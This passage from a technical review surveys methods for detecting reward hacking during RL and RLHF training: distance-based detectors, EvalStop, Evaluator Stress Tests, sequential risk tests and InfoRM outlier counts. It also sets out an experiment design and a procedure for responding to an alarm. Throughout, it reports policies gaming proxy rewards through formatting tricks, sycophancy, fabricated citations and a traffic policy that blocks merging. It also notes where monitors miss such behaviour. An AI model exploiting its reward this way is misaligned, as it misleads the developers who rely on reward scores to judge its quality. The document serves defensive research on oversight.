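Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested an earlier kind of distance-based detector in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used flawed proxy rewards to train policies of different sizes in simulations of road traffic and the response to COVID-19. In some cases, true reward dropped sharply once the policy passed a certain size. For example, a larger traffic policy stopped a car from merging, much like the exploit in Laidlaw's traffic simulation.

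Such sudden changes are hard to warn of early because the trend before them may look harmless. Pan and colleagues therefore gave their detectors a trusted policy whose true reward was acceptable. At regular points in a simulation, each detector measured the distance between the trusted and unknown policies' action probabilities, then combined these distances into a single score for the unknown policy.

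They tested three versions on 74 policies. One of the researchers had labelled 38 of these policies problematic. The table shows the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence | Mean Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
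| Traffic merging, limited area | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merging, speed instead of travel time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance both measure the difference between two probability distributions. Each detector did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one. An operator who didn't know the type of flaw in advance couldn't have known which detector to choose.

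These detectors compared actions, whereas a reward monitor compares scores. The experiment also did not measure lead times, because its policies differed in size, not training time. Its results are still a reason to test a distance on several kinds of flaw before relying on it.

### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

A monitor can also wait for an independent measure to fall. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping an RLHF run when its score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row. The paper tests this rule on simulated training curves. In 60% of the RLHF runs, on average, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the others, it kept improving apart from noise.

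| Stopping rule | Hacked runs stopped | Reported false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through training | 100% | 64.5% |
| When training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| After two falls in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The first rule always acts before the peak and never misses a hacked run, but it also stops every healthy RLHF run. The reported rate of 64.5% appears to include other kinds of training job in the denominator. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the first rule's rate must be 100%, and EvalStop's would be roughly 2%.

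EvalStop trades an early alarm for accuracy. The simulated RLHF runs had an evaluation after every 15% of training. If quality peaks at 60%, the two falls appear at 75% and 90%, so the rule stops the run 30 percentage points after the peak. Evaluations every 5% could reduce this delay to 10 points. The delay wastes computing time, but the system saves the best version of the policy, so the developers don't lose it.

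Noise makes the rule less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues set the standard deviation of the evaluation noise to 0.05, the rule caught 88.9% of hacked runs and the reported false alarm rate rose to 7.2%. They say they still need to test it on real training logs.

The simulator can't show whether a reward monitor would have raised an alarm earlier. It calculates the reward-model score from the training loss, which follows the same kind of curve in healthy and hacked runs. The reward scores fail to separate the two because the simulator was built that way, so this isn't a finding.

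### An experiment to validate the detector

A repeat search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that tests W1 on reward scores, with a stated threshold, against labelled reward hacking. The closest test is in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which examines mean reward, reward variance and KL divergence in image generation. The paper concludes that these measures are insufficient for detecting hacking, partly because reward statistics vary greatly between prompts.

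Two other papers describe similar methods for different data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for unusual responses in a reward model's internal representations instead of its scores. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a plan to use a Wasserstein distance between predicted next states, but the distance was never enabled because a simpler method already separated the classes.

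A direct test would need both hacked and clean training runs, with frequent measurements of true reward. CHERRL could supply them, because researchers can train the same model with and without the bonus. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the onset rules.** Before looking at any distances, the researchers choose one rule based on the spread of the shortcut and another based on a fall in true reward.
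2. **Train the policies.** They use several flaws, datasets and random seeds. Some clean runs should gain as much proxy reward as the hacked ones, or the monitor could succeed merely by detecting larger gains.
3. **Calibrate the monitor.** They choose the baseline, window and threshold on one group of runs, then leave them unchanged for the test. The test group should include flaws that were absent from calibration.
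4. **Replay the test runs in order.** At each step, the monitor receives only the scores available by then. The researchers record its first alarm.
5. **Compare it with simpler alarms.** One goes off at a fixed step and another when mean reward has risen by a set amount. All alarms should have the same false alarm rate on clean runs. The comparison could also include a method that looks beyond the scores, such as a stress test of the evaluator.

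The results should include the share of clean runs with an alarm, the share of hacked runs with an alarm before hacking begins, and the share of hacked runs with no alarm. An average lead time that leaves out hacked runs with no alarm would make the monitor look better than it is. The researchers should also compare the shares of clean and hacked runs that have an alarm by the same step. If 30% of clean runs have an alarm by step 200, the same rate among runs that start hacking after that step is not evidence of early warning.

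Comparison with a mean-reward alarm matters most for W1, because the two alarms would go off together whenever no quantile of the reward falls. W1 would be worth using only if it detected more hacked runs before the onset at the same false alarm rate, or detected them earlier without missing more of them.

The test would need many runs. Even with 60 clean runs, three false alarms would give a rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. *SimHack* required about 9,000 GPU hours for its 325 runs, or 28 GPU hours per run. At that rate, 60 clean and 60 hacked test runs would take about 3,300 GPU hours, plus the runs for calibration. The researchers plan to release their dataset, which records responses, rewards and detected hacking at each step. If it includes enough clean runs, others could do a first test without training new policies.

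## Measurements that separate exploitation from improvement

After a shift alarm, determining whether the responses got better or worse requires a measurement other than the distribution of proxy scores. The most direct option is to evaluate a sample of responses independently, for example with human ratings or hidden tests. An operator can also alter responses and rescore them to see which changes affect the evaluator's score, or look for responses that produce unusual internal representations in a reward model.

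### The gap between proxy and true reward

The proxy–true gap is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward for the same set of responses. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has changed since the start, because the proxy may already have overrated the starting policy.

The proxy reward and the human rating need a common scale before one is subtracted from the other. Otherwise, an arbitrary choice of units can determine whether the gap between them rises or falls. Suppose the average proxy reward rises from 3.0 to 4.2 while the average human rating rises from 6.0 to 6.3 out of 10. The gap, proxy minus human, rises by 0.9, from −3.0 to −2.1. Dividing every proxy score by 10 makes the gap fall by 0.18 instead, from −5.70 to −5.88.

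To calibrate the proxy, an operator can collect ratings for a sample of baseline responses and estimate the average rating at each proxy score. These averages give a predicted rating for each current response. The calibrated gap is the average predicted rating of current responses minus their average actual rating. It is zero in the baseline, and a positive value means that current responses are, on average, worse than baseline responses with the same scores. The change in average true reward equals the change in average predicted rating, which W1 limits, minus the calibrated gap, which W1 doesn't limit. In the earlier programming example, where exploits replaced honest solutions, the calibrated gap is 0.4 even though W1 is zero.

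The gap can be positive even when quality has improved. For example, if the average rating was 6.0 in the baseline and the current scores predict 7.0, an actual average of 6.5 gives a gap of 0.5. An operator therefore needs to look at the average rating as well as the gap.

### Four combinations of proxy and true reward

The proxy and the independent measure can each rise or fall, which gives four combinations. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) names these combinations and counts them in an experiment with policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A Claude model rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and these ratings stood in for true reward. The study compared responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy. The table shows the counts for PPO without a KL penalty.

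| Proxy reward | Judge's rating | Abahana's name | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse | 27 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

In the other 136 comparisons, the proxy reward, the rating or both stayed the same. If only the proxy rises, the taxonomy calls the result mixed or ambiguous, although it could count as reward hacking under broader definitions. Abahana also used a second judge, from OpenAI, and labels a result "evaluator gaming" when the two judges' ratings move in opposite directions.

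The reward hacking rate was 37 out of 256, or 14.5%, but much of this could be noise. If the proxy and the rating moved up and down at random, each of the four combinations would occur about 30 times. If the comparisons are independent, differences at least as large as those in the table would arise by chance about half the time. The main results count any change larger than 0.00000001, even though an unchanged policy can write a better or worse answer on its second attempt. An operator could measure this variation by sampling the same policy twice, then count only larger changes.

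Averaging over prompts reduces noise but can hide failures on particular prompts. In 3 of 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking, but some individual prompts did. Some of these apparent failures may not be real, because single comparisons are noisy.

Abahana also tried to predict which responses would count as reward hacking at the next checkpoint, using measurements such as the current proxy reward and judge ratings. The best model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen hacking case than to a randomly chosen other case 82% of the time, but only one in six of its warnings was correct. The training and test data shared prompts and runs, so the result may not hold for new ones. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the model's success, since an unusually high rating is likely to be followed by a lower one.

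### How many ratings are needed

The number of ratings depends on how small a fall the operator wants to detect and how much ratings vary between responses. For two windows with different prompts, a standard formula gives

ratings per window ≈ 12.4 × (standard deviation of ratings / fall in average rating)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall in a single test with a 5% false alarm rate. Using the same prompts in both windows reduces the number needed. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt.

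| Fall in average rating, in standard deviations | Ratings per window, different prompts | Ratings per window, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,237 | 618 |
| 0.2 | 309 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |

At five minutes per rating, detecting a fall of 0.2 with different prompts would take about 50 hours of work. Detecting large failures takes far fewer ratings. In the programming example, checking about 20 solutions from each window would usually reveal a fall in the honest share from 60% to 20%, while detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 280 from each window.

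The responses should be a random sample. Rating only the highest-scoring ones may reveal an exploit quickly, but it can't show how average quality has changed. Raters also shouldn't know which window a response comes from.

### Tests for harmful shifts

These sample sizes assume a single test. An operator who rates a few responses at every step needs a method that allows for repeated checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed one that also ignores harmless shifts. Each labelled response has a loss within a fixed range, such as 1 for an unacceptable answer and 0 for an acceptable one, and the expected loss is called the risk. The test has four steps:

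1. Choose a tolerance, the largest acceptable rise in risk.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the baseline risk from labelled baseline responses.
3. After each new label, update a lower confidence bound on the current risk.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. If the risk never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, no matter how often the operator checks.

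Suppose 20% of 1,000 labelled baseline responses were unacceptable and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 24.3% on the baseline risk at 97.5% confidence, so the alarm requires a lower bound on the current risk above 29.3%. If 40% of current responses are unacceptable, a single check at a sample size chosen in advance would need about 160 labels. A confidence sequence would need roughly 200 because it has to hold at every check.

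During training, this test has a clear advantage over a Wasserstein alarm because real improvement lowers the risk, so the test should not trigger however far the rewards rise. But the test can react slowly if a policy improves and then gets worse, because the current risk is an average over all labels so far. If the risk is 10% for the first 1,000 labels and then jumps to 40%, the average doesn't pass 25% until the operator has collected another 1,000 labels.

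As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This controls the average run length but not the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The guarantee for a single test allows the risk to drift but assumes independent observations, so labeling only one response per prompt is safer.

The later paper *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) applies another sequential method to the same problem. On average, it detects larger rises in risk sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered methods to the problem. Such methods generally use a model to predict the ratings of many responses, then correct the average using the model's errors on a smaller rated sample. If the predictions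 have a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, this can reduce the number of ratings needed by up to 64%. The reduction is smaller if the policy learns to exploit the predicting model, but new ratings still correct the average.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for exploits by changing a response and scoring it again. If a high score disappears when bullet points become paragraphs, the formatting probably earned it. For language models, the Evaluator Stress Test works as follows:

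1. **Change the format.** The test makes five versions of a response with a different structure, such as paragraphs instead of bullet points, but the same meaning and nearly the same length. F is the original score minus the average score of these versions.
2. **Change the wording.** It makes five more versions that paraphrase the response or extract its key information while keeping the format. C is the original score minus their average score.
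3. **Check the versions.** Each must have a similarity to the original above 0.85 on an automatic measure. A second model must also judge that each text implies the other, with a probability above 0.7.
4. **Calculate the share due to format.** This is F / (F + C), with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The test flags the response if the result exceeds 0.6.

In one of the paper's examples, a good summary has F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so the share is 0.35 and the test doesn't flag it. A repetitive summary with many headers has F = 0.31 and C = −0.12. Its share is 1.63, which is above the threshold but also above the supposed maximum of 1.

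The formula is unreliable when C is negative or close to zero. With F = 0.10 and C = −0.12, the share is −5, so the test would miss a response whose format raised its score. C is small when the evaluator is good, because a paraphrase should get nearly the same score as the original. If C is 0.01, even a trivial format effect of F = 0.03 gives a share of 0.75. Requiring F to exceed a minimum value would prevent such false alarms.

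The validity checks matter because a version that changes the meaning may deserve a different score. About 94% of format changes and 92% of wording changes passed. People agreed that the versions were equivalent in 87% of cases. When format changes failed the checks, the false positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

The reported accuracy is for the stress test combined with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. The abstract gives a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that were exploits) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploits that were flagged). These figures match the results for one task with one judge, the highest in the paper's breakdown by task and judge. The precision of 71.7% and recall of 75.2% given elsewhere in the paper look like the better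 overall estimates because they cover all 1,200 human-labelled cases.

About 17% of the labelled cases were exploits. Precision would be much lower early in a training run, when exploits are rarer. If only 2% of responses were exploits, the same recall and a false positive rate of 6.2% would give a precision of about 20%, so four out of five flagged responses would not be exploits.

The stress test mainly detects exploits that depend on format. On its own, it caught 76% of those but only 14% of confident hallucinations, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of fabricated citations. Tracking the correlation with human ratings caught 67% to 71% of these other exploits.

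Akter and colleagues also report that the alarm went off a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline (interquartile range two to four). They sampled responses at ten checkpoints in each experimental setting and dated the decline to when the win rate with human raters fell below 50%. In their summarisation example with GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the ten checkpoints, and the alarm went off at the fourth.

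That alarm needed recent human ratings, so the result doesn't show that the stress test alone gives early warning. The timing is also hard to reconcile with the paper's protocol, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them. The false positive rates are per response, so they don't show how often a whole clean run would trigger an alarm.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the work, had no stress test. It applied six detectors to game-playing and simulated-control agents. One flagged an episode when a measure of the difference between the ratio of proxy to true reward and its usual value exceeded 0.3. Another flagged a fall of more than 0.5 in the correlation between the two rewards. Both thresholds were fixed and required a measurement of true reward,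 which is often unavailable when people train language models.

That version reported a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. The 2026 paper presents these figures as results of the stress test in reinforcement learning, but its appendix describes the same six detectors, so the figures are weak evidence for the stress test itself.

### Outliers inside the reward model

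A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before reducing it to a score. Two responses with the same score can have very different representations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces InfoRM, a reward model whose training penalises information in the representation that doesn't help predict human preferences. The idea is that exploitative responses will then look unlike those of the starting policy. The detection method has four steps:

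1. **Collect representations.** InfoRM processes responses from the starting policy and from the policy in training.
2. **Measure each distance.** For a response with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

 d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

 where μ is the average representation of the starting policy's responses and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together.
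3. **Calculate a p-value.** If the starting policy's representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has numbers. The p-value is the chance of a distance at least this large.
4. **Count the outliers.** The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of responses with a p-value below a cut-off, such as 0.01.

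The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each direction normally varies. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response at (2, 0) has d² = 4 and a p-value of 0.14. A response at (0, 0.5) is closer to the average in ordinary distance but has d² = 25 and a p-value of about 0.000004, because the second number is rarely that far from 0.

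The researchers tested the method with four language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as reward hacking if they were excessively cautious, off-target, or wordy and repetitive. These responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the others, but the two groups overlapped heavily in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. In runs that used a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. Win rates against the starting policy also fell late in these runs.

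MOP rose as outliers appeared in InfoRM's representations, but this can't confirm that MOP detects reward hacking, because MOP is a count of those outliers. The GPT-4 labels and falling win rates are better evidence, though GPT-4 is an imperfect judge.

Outliers were not a reliable sign of reward hacking in a standard reward model, so a developer can't simply apply the distance to an existing one. A developer could instead train InfoRM as a separate monitor, as the researchers did in effect when they used it to examine responses from policies trained with a standard reward model.

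Even with InfoRM, a policy could produce outliers by learning a useful skill that the starting policy lacked. The method could also miss an exploit that the starting policy already used often, since those responses would help define what is normal.

A cut-off of 0.01 doesn't guarantee that only 1% of harmless responses count as outliers. The researchers removed extreme responses before the chi-squared test to make the reference data closer to normal, but this also makes the spread look smaller. For a single normally distributed variable, for example, removing everything beyond two standard deviations would raise the share of harmless responses counted as outliers from 1% to about 2.3%. An operator can measure the actual rate on starting-policy responses that weren't used to estimate μ and Σ.

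Detectors that rely on internal representations can also lose accuracy as the policy trains, as Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm on the reward distribution should start an investigation, with the cheapest checks first:

1. **Check the anchor set and prompt mix.** Rescore the anchor set, and recompute W1 with the baseline's mix of prompts. If the reward model or the prompts explain the shift, fix the reward model or update the comparison.
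2. **Read the highest-scoring responses.** Compare them with baseline responses to the same prompts and look for a feature that could raise the score without improving the answer. Then search a larger sample to estimate how common the feature is. If it is a matter of format, a stress test can show how much it adds to the score.
3. **Sample the independent measure.** Collect ratings for a random sample from both windows, using the same prompts where possible. Calculate the change in average rating and the calibrated gap. This step is necessary even if the top responses look fine, because many exploits have ordinary scores.
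4. **Decide what to do with the run.** The table gives a reasonable default for each result.

| Proxy reward | Independent measure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Continue, and consider a new baseline |
| Higher | Lower | Pause and repair the reward |
| Higher | No clear change | Collect more ratings before training much further |
| Lower | Lower | Pause and check the training settings |
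| Lower | Higher | Check whether the reward model underrates good responses |

A result of "no clear change" may only mean the sample was too small. With 155 prompts in both windows and a correlation of 0.5, a test would detect a fall of 0.1 standard deviations only about a third of the time. A higher average can also hide a serious exploit on a few prompts, so a clear example from the second step may justify a repair even if overall quality has improved.

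Training can often continue while people collect ratings, because developers can return to a saved checkpoint. Pausing immediately makes more sense if the policy can affect real systems or if the responses already show a dangerous exploit.

OpenAI says in a post on measuring alignment that it tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across training steps during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It warns that its monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

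Developers can repair the reward by adding rated examples of the exploit to the reward model's training data, or by penalising the feature directly. Akter and colleagues tried responses that their detectors triggered automatically, including cutting the scores of exploitative outputs by 20% and randomly changing the judge. The human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%, compared with 54.2% when they added computing time without the detectors.

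Before resuming training, developers should check that the repaired reward model scores known exploits below honest responses to the same prompts. They should include some exploits absent from the repair data, since the model may have learned to recognise only those examples. They can then restart training from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread, with newly scored baseline responses and proxy scores recalibrated against ratings.
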